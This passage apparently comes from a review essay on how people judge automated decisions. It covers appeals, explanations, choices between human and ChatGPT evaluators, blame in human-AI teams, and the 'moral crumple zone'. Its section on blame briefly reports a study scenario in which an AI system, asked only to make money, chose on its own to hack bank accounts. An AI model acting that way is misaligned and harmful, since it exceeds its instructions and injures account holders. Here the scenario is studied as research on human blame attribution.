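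In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) studied how people would like an organisation to review an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, but they also wanted to take part in the review and get an answer soon.

Appeals are also hardest to provide when speed matters. In the pymetrics data, about 1,000 applications for the average position did not get a recommendation. If one in ten applicants appealed and each review took 15 minutes, a recruiter would need 25 hours for a single position. Reviewing all the rejected applications would take about 250 hours. Offering appeals therefore takes much less recruiter time than having a recruiter decide every case, but only as long as most rejected applicants do not appeal.

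Human review, even when quick and friendly, can also leave errors that software repeats across many cases uncorrected. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public submissions on Australia's ethical framework for AI. Many called for human review or other established channels, such as an ombudsman, but few considered whether these would suit algorithmic decisions. Organisations designed such channels to catch human errors and biases. If the software misreads a common date format, a reviewer who reopens one file can correct that applicant's record, but the same error remains in the files of everyone who did not appeal. Reviewing appeals with more software would be faster, but it would probably attract the same complaints about dignity and individual justice as the original decision.

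### Better ratings for the same decision

An obvious objection is that the explanations and hearings did not improve the decisions. The graduate was rejected whether or not the university explained why, and John stayed in jail with or without a hearing. Yet causal reasons even raised participants' ratings of the outcome of automated decisions, by about 1.16 points. An organisation with a bad algorithm could use explanations, like a nominal human reviewer, to make its process look better than it is.

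The main evidence for this objection is the empty sentence, a mere reference to the regulations, which raised ratings of automated decisions by 0.30 points and of human decisions by 0.39. Causal reasons raised ratings about four times as much for automated decisions and just over twice as much for human ones. An agency could add an empty sentence to every letter at no cost. In the admission case, an empty reason from a human did as well as an individual one.

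In the same figures, however, three quarters of the benefit for automated decisions depended on what the letter said, so its content mattered a great deal to participants. It may also be reasonable to rate an outcome as fairer after learning the reason for it. A reader who knows that the graduate lacked two credits has grounds to think the university treated her correctly, while a reader given no reason cannot rule out that it rejected her arbitrarily.

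This reply works only if the reasons are true, and participants had no way to check them. Henning and Langenbach did not include a false or misleading reason, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed one. An organisation can also mislead people without lying, by choosing from several true counterfactuals the one they will accept most easily. It may have a motive to do so, since a true counterfactual can reveal that the model relied on a criterion the law forbids.

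A better reply is that the person affected by a decision can often check facts that a reader of vignettes cannot. In the earlier example, the software dropped two years of Dana's experience because it misread a date. A letter citing the applicable regulations would give her no reason to suspect this. If the letter instead explains that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, she will see the mistake at once, because she has those two years. Her correction can then improve the decision if someone with the power to change it reads her reply. Applicants therefore need both reasons, so that they know what to challenge, and a way to appeal, so that the company can correct its mistake.

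But reasons for a single result also limit what people can contest. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which shows that it was appropriate by some standard. The mother's letter explains that the nearby centres are full but does not justify the rules that gave the places to other families. People may want to challenge such rules, the source of the data or the use of an algorithm at all, and information about their own result gives them little basis for doing so.

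Written reasons can make an automated decision seem nearly as fair as a human one to people reading about a stranger. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who imagined receiving a decision themselves, from Amsterdam's planned system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Besides a better letter, these interviewees still wanted to discuss the information with civil servants or outside advisers, such as legal counsellors, who could answer their questions, and to know who was responsible for the decision.

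## What people choose when they can pick the decider

People do not necessarily avoid automated decisions that they rate as unfair. Most fairness ratings concern imaginary cases, but in a few studies people's pay depended on which decider they chose. In hiring, people's choices lean the same way as their ratings, but less strongly. In an experiment on sharing money, most people chose an algorithm but then rated humans' decisions more highly.

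### Paid applications judged by people or ChatGPT

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, asked 1,191 UK residents to write a short application for a "job" that rewarded skill at mental arithmetic. Candidates described their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done in an earlier round. They could then take a certain £4 or apply, which paid £16 if their file scored highest in a group of four and nothing otherwise. Evaluators scored every file, whether or not the candidate applied, so a candidate's chance of winning did not depend on who else applied.

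A candidate who cared only about expected earnings should apply if

(chance of the top score) × £16 > £4,

which means a chance above one in four. That is also the average candidate's chance, so anyone who expected to beat the average had a reason to apply.

Candidates made this choice for each of four arrangements. Either a human employer or ChatGPT scored the files alone, or one of them set the final score after seeing the other's. An employer who sees ChatGPT's score makes an advised decision. When ChatGPT sees the employer's score, the roles are reversed, and the human contributes to the result but cannot change it. The percentages who applied were as follows:

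| Candidates | Human alone | Human, advised by ChatGPT | ChatGPT, advised by human | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33.11 | 32.44 | 30.95 | 29.95 |
| Women | 33.39 | 31.02 | 29.83 | 28.81 |

With ChatGPT alone, applications fell by 3.2 percentage points among men (19 fewer applicants) and 4.6 points among women (27 fewer), and both drops are statistically significant. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deters women more, but the 1.4-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.2 points judging from their regressions.

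The hybrids fell between the human alone and ChatGPT alone. For men and women together, applications dropped by 1.5 points when the human had the final say and by 2.8 points when ChatGPT did. Only the second drop is significant, and among women it was 3.6 points. When the human decides with ChatGPT's advice, the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 3.7 points, so this arrangement may deter nobody or nearly as many people as ChatGPT alone. The employer scored each file before seeing ChatGPT's score, so it is unclear from the experiment whether a human who reviewed in name only would attract as many applicants.

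Hiding candidates' gender from the evaluators made no detectable difference. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler in which workers chose a hiring algorithm more often when they knew it ignored gender. But those workers all had to apply and could choose only who judged their application.

Field evidence on women's applications suggests the opposite. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite recruitment experiments in the tech industry by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. The women largely believed that AI would be less prejudiced than a person. Real applicants may also judge a company by its use of AI, a factor absent from an arithmetic contest between strangers.

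### Who stayed away, and how they would have scored

Before the applications, candidates had chosen how to be paid for a round of arithmetic. They could take 40p per correct answer, or £1.60 per correct answer if they beat three others and nothing if they did not. The 37% of men and 31% of women who chose the contest count as competitive. Their application rates, in per cent, differed sharply from everyone else's:

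| Candidates | Human alone | Human, advised by ChatGPT | ChatGPT, advised by human | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive men | 55.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Competitive women | 55.4 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Other men | 20.3 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Other women | 23.4 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Competitive men applied about equally often however they were evaluated. Irlenbusch and colleagues attribute the overall drop mainly to non-competitive candidates, which fits the men's figures better than the women's. When ChatGPT decided alone, the application rate fell by 5.4 points among competitive women and 4.2 points among other women. The larger drop is not statistically significant, but there were only 184 competitive women. The two groups of women differed more clearly when a human decided with algorithmic advice. Competitive women then applied as often as when a human decided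 alone, while the other women's rate was still about 3.5 points lower.

Non-competitive women applied less often whenever ChatGPT took part, and Irlenbusch and colleagues single them out as the group most deterred by AI. But with ChatGPT alone, non-competitive men's application rate fell just as far, from a lower starting point.

The non-competitive women received the highest average score from ChatGPT, 6.24 out of 10. Competitive women averaged 6.16, non-competitive men 4.86 and competitive men 4.71. Human employers gave all four groups nearly the same average, between 6.6 and 6.8. Competitive men had expected 6.76 from ChatGPT, about two points more than they got, while the non-competitive women had expected only 5.86. Some women may therefore have passed up a contest they had a good chance of winning.

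But their lead over each group of men is only marginally significant, because ChatGPT's scores varied widely. ChatGPT also scored the written applications, and its scores were only weakly related to arithmetic skill, so a high score does not mean someone is the best candidate. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, and another model might not favour the same applications.

### A majority for the algorithm

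In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people choose who would divide their earnings. The 192 participants who faced this choice, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), a counting task (effort) and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then paired the participants, and a third party could redistribute each type of token within the pair. Each member chose a person or an algorithm to do this, and if they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

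The human decider was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people surveyed about fair divisions. For example, if one member of a pair had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

Each participant chose six times, with a different partner each time, and they chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected such a majority only if the human might be biased. Even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group, so to test this they told some participants which of two paintings their partner and the human decider preferred. The algorithm's share stayed between 63% and 65% whether the human shared the participant's taste, the partner's or both.

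One possible reason is that participants were comparing a single stranger with the pooled judgment of several hundred people, and they may have liked the pooling more than the automation. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The human also had little chance to show any advantage, because he saw only the token counts and could not consider anyone's circumstances, as people might hope a recruiter would.

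After making all six choices, participants saw the results and rated them. For the same division of tokens, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness. The difference in fairness was only marginally significant in the main analysis. The working paper, also titled *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), had described the decisions as equally fair because the difference fell to 0.12 points and was no longer significant when participants who had no choice of decider were included.

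The algorithm also made more decisions that followed no recognisable principle. Splitting everything equally or leaving everything alone is consistent, but redistributing what people earned by effort while letting them keep what they won on a coin toss is harder to justify. The algorithm could do this because it drew its answer separately for each type of token. About 13% of its decisions were inconsistent in this sense, compared with 3% of the human ones. Inconsistency lowered perceived fairness by 1.38 points, so the extra inconsistent decisions lowered the algorithm's average fairness rating by a further 0.14 points (0.10 × 1.38).

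Participants could not have known about this weakness when they chose, so they did not contradict themselves by choosing the algorithm and then rating it lower. But they did not choose again after seeing the results, and the majority might have shrunk if they had.

### When people turn to the algorithm

Job applicants may prefer a human decider because they hope to win that person over. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an HR manager decides and one where an AI system does. Participants considered the AI more impartial, but about 77% wanted the manager. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one objected that the AI "doesn't take into account my charm".

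In a second experiment, 369 participants chose between a person described as biased and an AI system that ignored demographic characteristics, in decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the person was biased in their favour, 63% chose the person. When the bias was against them, 19% did. When they did not know which way the bias went, 63% chose the AI. Participants said which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, loan or place, so their answers show how people try to get a good outcome more than what they consider fair.

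Milder bias had a smaller effect. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. The share who wanted an AI interviewer was 19% among those who imagined being respected and 41% among those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in the second group still chose the human, so awareness of bias does not always lead a majority to choose the algorithm.

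Such expectations may depend on who works in a public service. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, start from the theory that citizens view a service more favourably if its officials share their background. The conference paper *Humans or Machines* applies this theory to traffic enforcement, where a camera could replace a police officer whom drivers suspect of bias. On this theory, the camera should appeal most to drivers who see few people like themselves in the police force.

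Better performance can also lead people to choose an algorithm. Participants in Bansak and Paulson's experiment preferred humans when performance was equal, so an algorithm needed better figures to attract the average participant. People gave the measures of performance about the same relative weight for humans and algorithms. They disagreed much more about whether humans or algorithms would perform better in practice. Publishing a record of results might therefore change some people's choices, if they believe it.

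### Stated preferences still favour humans

The Hamburg result is unusual. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) surveyed representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human to an algorithm. The majority shrank by 11 percentage points when participants read a brief account of the data the algorithm used.

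More recent evidence comes from Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each of 777 US participants considered one setting and rated how acceptable human and automated decision-making would be there. The percentages who found each at least somewhat acceptable were as follows:

| Setting | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8 | 44.3 |
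| Mortgages | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Prison sentences | 45.7 | 32.9 |
| Health insurance | 49.0 | 48.0 |

Participants found human decisions significantly more acceptable than automated ones in every setting except insurance. Human decisions were much less acceptable there than in hiring or lending, while automated decisions were about equally acceptable in all three. Some participants worried that insurance employees under pressure to meet quotas would assess customers unfairly. This fits the earlier finding that a human reassures people only if they trust that human.

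Participants again rated imaginary cases. The software in these cases only estimated a risk, such as the risk that a borrower would default, and another company used the estimate to make its decision. Participants may therefore have been rating something closer to an advised decision than to automated decision-making.

### How far ratings predict choices

Ratings and paid choices in hiring agree on the order of the arrangements: human decisions do best, advised decisions come next and automated decisions do worst. They disagree on the size of the differences. Across men and women, ChatGPT alone lowered applications by 3.9 points from about 33%, which converts to

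0.039 ÷ √(0.33 × 0.67) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

In the meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues, reactions to automated workplace decisions were about 0.32 standard deviations worse than reactions to human ones, a difference four times as large. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but it suggests that many people who dislike an automated procedure will still go through it. Job seekers have likewise reported that they doubt an employer's right to use AI but are moderately willing to apply.

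What people expect to gain may predict their choices better than their opinion of the procedure does. In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, candidates who expected higher scores applied more often, while six measures of attitude, including trust in AI and its perceived objectivity, did not predict applications in the full sample. All four groups expected ChatGPT to score them 0.6 to 0.75 points lower than a human would. Because the prize depended on rank, this could explain why they applied less often under ChatGPT only if they thought it would mark them down more than their rivals. Candidates reported their expectations after choosing whether to apply, so they may have adjusted them to match their choice.

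Chugunova and Luhan's working paper describes an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where some workers received their lists of items to collect from a computer and others from a manager. Workers who received their lists from the computer considered the assignment fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently. People tend to accept algorithms more readily when following instructions, as these workers were, than when their worth is being judged.

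How much this affects real applications also depends on people's alternatives. Candidates in the arithmetic contest had already written their application, and they could collect £4 by staying out. An applicant like Dana has to spend an evening on the forms, which may make her quicker to give up if she dislikes the procedure. But if nearly every employer screens with software, she gains little by avoiding one of them, and an employer can't tell from her application whether she finds the process fair. An employer that surveys only its applicants will also miss the people who chose not to apply.

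## Who is blamed when the decision is wrong

People usually rate or choose a procedure before they know whether its decision is right. If the decision proves wrong, they look for someone to blame. A human who had the final say is an obvious person to blame, but when the decision was automated, people can blame only the software and the organisations behind it.

Experiments measure only whom people blame, which may not match who was responsible. People can blame an employee who had no control over the outcome, or excuse a manager who had a lot of control.

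### A loan officer paired with an AI system

When a human and an AI system share a task and it is unclear which of them caused a mistake, onlookers hold the human more responsible than they would if the human's teammate were also human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found this pattern in four experiments with 1,801 participants. In all four, a two-member team processes loans for a bank, and an internal audit finds that the team made a mistake but not which member made it.

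Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human. In one experiment, 602 onlookers read about an employee whose partner was either an AI system or a colleague. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, so that the bank lent them more than they could repay, onlookers gave the employee 64.6 points with an AI partner and 51.4 with a human one. (The paper's summary table has 65.6 instead of 64.6, which does not fit its regression results.) When the team had only mixed up file numbers, the figures were 65.0 and 53.8, so the seriousness of the mistake made little difference.

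Participants who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI system. The increase was from 40.8 to 47.8 in the first experiment and about 10 points in two later ones. Nyilasy and colleagues consider this remarkable because people tend to shift blame away from themselves. Still, participants with an AI partner in the first experiment put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI system.

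The proposed explanation is that people see an AI system as less autonomous because it works within limits that humans set. In the experiment with 602 onlookers, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point effect (44%). Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame. In another experiment, participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague (for example, that it was less able to tell right from wrong), but this did not explain why they held the human more responsible.

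Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the rational answer, since the story contains no evidence against either team member. That is clearly true of two humans, but someone who thinks software cannot deserve blame would have to put all 100 points on the employee, because the slider did not let participants blame the bank or the vendor. Participants also disagreed much more when the partner was an AI. When the team had falsified records, the standard deviation of their answers was 22.7 points with an AI partner and 10.8 with a human one, so an average of about 65 does not describe a typical view.

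The human's share of the blame probably also depends on how much onlookers know. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants what a user and an AI system had each contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each separately, from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 86.7 and the system 47.4. When the user had only asked the system to make money and the system had chosen to hack the accounts, they gave the system 73.7 and the user 49.7. Theft is very different from a lending decision, but the result suggests that people who know the software went wrong do not automatically blame the human who worked with it.

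### Following advice from a person or from software

The loan experiments did not specify which team member had the final say. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, separated the roles clearly and let participants punish people with real money. First, 60 decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Most had read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 recommending either the selfish or the generous option.

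A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated these choices. They knew who or what had written the advice and which option it recommended, but did not see its text. For each type of case, an evaluator could spend up to 20 points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The researchers randomly selected a tenth of the evaluators and carried out one punishment decision from each.

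Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the one in the loan experiments: 0 means that the decision-maker is fully responsible and 100 that the adviser is. For people who had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if a human had written it and 35.7 if GPT-4 had. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives the decision-maker's share, which makes the two sets of experiments comparable:

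| What onlookers judged | Human's share with a human partner or adviser | Human's share with an AI partner or adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Loan team falsified records | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Loan team mixed up file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loan team discriminated | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Person followed selfish advice | 62.2 | 64.3 |

When an AI is involved, the human's share of the blame is almost the same in every row. The rows differ mainly in how much blame onlookers put on a second human, who gets nearly half as a teammate but only 38% as an adviser. Onlookers may treat an AI system as an adviser even when they are told it is a teammate. The tasks differ too much to be sure, but if this is right, replacing a human adviser with software adds very little to the blame on the person who decides.

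The two-point difference in the last row was statistically significant, but Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory, and it did not affect punishment. Evaluators spent 4.35 points punishing someone who had followed selfish human advice and 4.33 punishing someone who had followed selfish AI advice. The data rule out a true difference of more than about a third of a point. Punishment may have been similar because evaluators could punish only the decision-maker and so paid little attention to the adviser.

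*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 participants, using real defendants' records from Broward County, Florida. In the first, an AI program or an experienced judge advised a junior judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, an AI program or a judge decided alone. The study cannot show whether AI advice takes blame away from the judge who follows it, because participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser.

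When the study compared humans and AI programs in the same role, participants blamed human advisers only 0.11 points more than AI advisers on a seven-point scale, and human deciders 0.03 points more than AI deciders. Neither difference was significant. Yet participants agreed more strongly that the humans had authority over the matter than that the AI programs did, by 0.75 points for advisers and 0.89 for deciders. They also agreed more strongly that the humans had the necessary skills, and they praised human deciders more than AI ones. So people may blame software for a bad result even if they doubt that it should have had the role.

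### Weaker outrage when an algorithm discriminates

People react less angrily to discrimination when an algorithm causes it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. Either an HR specialist or an algorithm had given women lower scores at the first stage, so a committee of executives rarely saw their applications. Among the 770 participants in the main analysis, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 when the specialist had scored the applications and 61.1 when the algorithm had, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

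Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than a person, and this accounted for the whole difference in outrage. Five further studies, on race, age and gender, found the same pattern, with differences from 0.26 standard deviations in a large British sample to 0.80 in a sample of 122. People also held an employer less responsible, and were less likely to find it legally liable, if its algorithm had discriminated. They gave a company less credit when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced gender inequality.

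Participants were more outraged if the algorithm came from male programmers at a firm known for sexist practices. They seem to have looked for a person whose motives could explain the result, and to have been angrier when they found one.

It is less certain that people generally see algorithms as free of prejudice. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite from four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. The paper is a conference poster, and its short abstract does not explain the conflict.

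The outrage studies may be consistent with the bail experiments, in which people blamed humans and AI about equally. Outrage at discrimination depends heavily on motive. When a released defendant commits a crime, the error is usually a bad prediction, and people can blame a program for that without thinking it meant harm.

### How responsible the human feels

An employee may feel much more or much less responsible than onlookers think he is. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this feeling depends on the choices that software leaves open. In the study, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out up to five as unsafe, leaving one, two, four or six to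 choose from, depending on the participant's group. The available actions always included a correct one, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

Afterwards, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood less of the situation, which fits the view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

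Participants offered only one action could still refuse it, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. Chiodo and colleagues likewise do not consider merely being able to stop a program a real influence on its output. Participants did not clearly assign the responsibility they no longer felt to anyone else. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same, and the results for the AI system are ambiguous.

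In the last round, nobody could have prevented the crash, however many actions they had. Participants with several actions may have felt more responsible because they remembered earlier crashes that they really had caused. They had made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, when the right choice would have saved the drone. Their stronger feeling of responsibility is therefore not clear evidence that merely seeming to have a choice makes people feel responsible.

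The result is hard to apply to decisions about people. A drone crash is immediate and obvious, while a recruiter seldom finds out that an applicant he rejected would have done the job well. The participants were also novices with nothing at stake, whereas a judge or caseworker has professional duties and may have to face the person concerned. The drone software removed only bad options, while hiring software can remove the best candidate from the list.

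The number of options is also a poor measure of control in hiring. A recruiter who can click "advance" or "reject" always has two options, even if he has ten seconds and sees only a score. If the drone result applied to him, he would feel about as responsible as a colleague who had studied the file. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding pseudo-choices, which make the overseer feel responsible without giving him a useful alternative.

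### What an official risks by following advice or ignoring it

Officials can often foresee which mistakes they will be blamed for, and advice given before a decision can change which mistakes those are. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this effect in a Kentucky reform. Judges there could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail. The risk calculation stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

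In Albright's model, a judge cares only about damage to his or her reputation. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant may stay in jail, which has some cost to the judge. If the judge releases the defendant without it, the cost comes from any misconduct that follows. The judge sets money bail if

(chance of detention × cost of detaining) < (chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake).

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a judge gives detaining someone a weight of 2 and a visible mistake a weight of 10. The expected weight of setting money bail is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the judge sets it whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds 10%. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame and halves the weight of a mistake to 5, this threshold rises to 20%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, based on the same information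 about the defendant.

If recommendations only gave judges predictions, the reform should have changed nothing for judges who already used the risk levels. Albright estimates that judges had used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people on minor charges with no risk factors, who were obviously low-risk.

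These results fit the theory that recommendations protect judges from blame, but Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because they did not want to give a reason for overriding it. A statute also protects a judge from blame better than a vendor's score does, because the judge can say the law called for release.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when the advice is harsh. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation, the penalty for a mistake might be 20 instead of 10, and the threshold in the example would fall to 5%. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so the reform provides no evidence on this. But Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match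 the risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go once an algorithm had rated that person high-risk.

In the punishment experiment, evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish person who had received no advice. They spent about 20% less if the person had followed selfish advice, and about 13% more if the person had ignored generous advice. They also punished generous people slightly more if those people had ignored selfish advice, spending about 2.2 points instead of 1.9. Advice from GPT-4 had much the same effects as human advice. The choices were about money and a charity, but the results suggest that following software's advice can reduce the blame people receive, and that ignoring it can increase that blame.

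A recruiter risks more blame for advancing a weak candidate than for rejecting a good one. If the recruiter advances Dana despite her score of 38 and she does badly, his manager may ask why he ignored the software. If he rejects her, probably nobody will find out that she would have done well. Bail decisions are similar, because a detained defendant cannot show that release would have been safe. In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants also blamed judges and programs about a point more for granting bail than for refusing it. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a strong reason to follow harsh advice and a weaker one to follow lenient advice, whatever he thinks of the case.

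### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who has little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the system and the organisations responsible for it by taking the blame.

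This is compatible with the evidence that advice protects officials, because the two ideas use different standards. Someone who follows selfish advice gets less punishment than someone who is selfish without advice, but onlookers still assign the advised person 62–64% of the responsibility. Whether that is too much depends on how much control the person had. In the punishment experiment, decision-makers could choose freely between two simple options, so a large share was reasonable. The same share would be much harder to justify for a recruiter who had ten seconds per file and reversed one rejection in 200.

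The loan experiments come closer to a moral crumple zone, because onlookers put more responsibility on an employee without any evidence that he had made the mistake. They seem to have done so because they assumed that the human had more freedom to act than the AI system. If so, a mistaken belief about control creates the crumple zone, and onlookers might blame the employee less if they learned how little he could change. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that frontline employees may be blamed unfairly and recommend recording who can override the system and how.

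The hacking experiments partly support both sides. In one version, a person hacked bank accounts because an AI system told them to. Participants gave this person about 87 points of blame, as much as they had given a user who ordered an AI system to do the same. They evidently did not think that obeying software excused an obvious crime. But when Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, participants blamed the user less, especially if the user had only asked the system to make money. People may blame a human more when nobody mentions the other people involved.

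The drone experiment concerns the operator's own feelings, so it cannot show whom others would blame. Together with the loan results, it suggests that an operator with only one real option may feel hardly responsible while onlookers assume that he was in charge. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure how both the operator and onlookers see the same failure.

The evidence supports one half of Elish's idea, that onlookers tend to leave most of the responsibility with a human who works with AI. None of these experiments shows that they still do so when they know the human had little control, or that the human's presence reduces the blame on the organisation. Testing whether it reduces that blame would require participants to rate the recruiter, the employer and the vendor separately for the same wrongful rejection, with and without the recruiter having the final say.

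### Who answers for an automated decision

An automated decision has no operator to blame, and some philosophers argue that nobody may deserve the blame. Lima and colleagues trace this "responsibility gap" idea to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias. A system that learns from data can behave in ways its developers did not foresee and its users cannot control, so neither group fully meets the conditions for responsibility.

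The argument is more convincing for a single decision than for the policy behind it. Suppose the company in Dana's case knows from tests that its software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply. Nobody can foresee that Dana will be among those rejected, but the managers can expect about 100 such mistakes. They chose the software, set the cut-off at 50 and decided that no one would check the rejections, so they knew the general risk and controlled it. If they never measured the error rate, their ignorance is a poor excuse, because they could have measured it.

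The developer is responsible for different things, because its engineers can discover that the parser misreads a common date format and correct this for every customer. They do not know how many applicants the company can interview or whether anyone there reads the rejected files. The two years missing from Dana's experience would then be mainly the developer's fault, while the lack of any check to catch the error would be mainly the employer's. Their shares of the blame do not have to add up to 100%, since either party could have prevented the rejection.

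Onlookers readily blame developers. In the hacking experiment, the developer had either ignored the results of a safety test or failed to run one, and participants rated its causal role about equally high in both cases. When the user had planned and ordered the crime, participants nevertheless thought that the developer had been best able to foresee it. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI system's. However, the story made the developer's negligence explicit, and onlookers usually know much less about how a company tested its hiring software.

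An organisation that uses an algorithm may be blamed less than it should be. Findings by Bigman and colleagues suggest that an employer attracts less blame for discrimination if an algorithm did the screening, even though the employer chose the algorithm and could have compared its results for men and women. Because a biased algorithm would bring the employer less blame than a biased recruiter, the employer would have less reason to look for the bias.

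Of the statements about responsibility in the bail experiments, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decider should justify its conclusion, and they expected this of an AI judge as much as of a human one. Software can produce an explanation, but it has no money to compensate anyone and no position to lose, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it did.

When no identifiable person answers for an automated rejection, it is usually because of how the company has organised the process. Dana's letter comes from "the recruitment team", the team may refer her to the vendor, and the vendor may reply that the employer set the criteria. Whatever the law requires, the company could name a manager who monitors the system's errors and can get an explanation from the vendor, reopen cases and change the cut-off. That manager could better answer for the rejection than a recruiter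 who had formally approved it, because the recruiter could explain why he followed the score but probably not why it was 38.

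## How much an advised human controls the decision

Giving a human the final say supports accountability only if that person can reject bad advice and sometimes does. A recruiter who always follows the software has no effect on the result, but one who often overrules it may also reject good advice. Whether the recruiter's control improves decisions depends on both the mistakes they correct and the mistakes they add.

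### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose that an algorithm's recommendation is either right or wrong, and that a human either accepts or reverses it. The final error rate then depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- c, the share of wrong recommendations that the human corrects;
- w, the share of right recommendations that the human wrongly reverses.

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

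The first term is the errors that the human leaves in place, and the second is the errors that the human adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiring software misjudges 10% of applications, and that a recruiter corrects 30% of its errors but reverses 5% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 applications, the software misjudges 100. The recruiter corrects 30 of these and leaves 70. He also reverses 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, which makes 115 mistakes. The error rate is 11.5%, compared with 10% if the software had decided alone.

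The recruiter lowers the error rate only if he removes more errors than he adds:

ec > (1 − e)w, or equivalently c/w > (1 − e)/e

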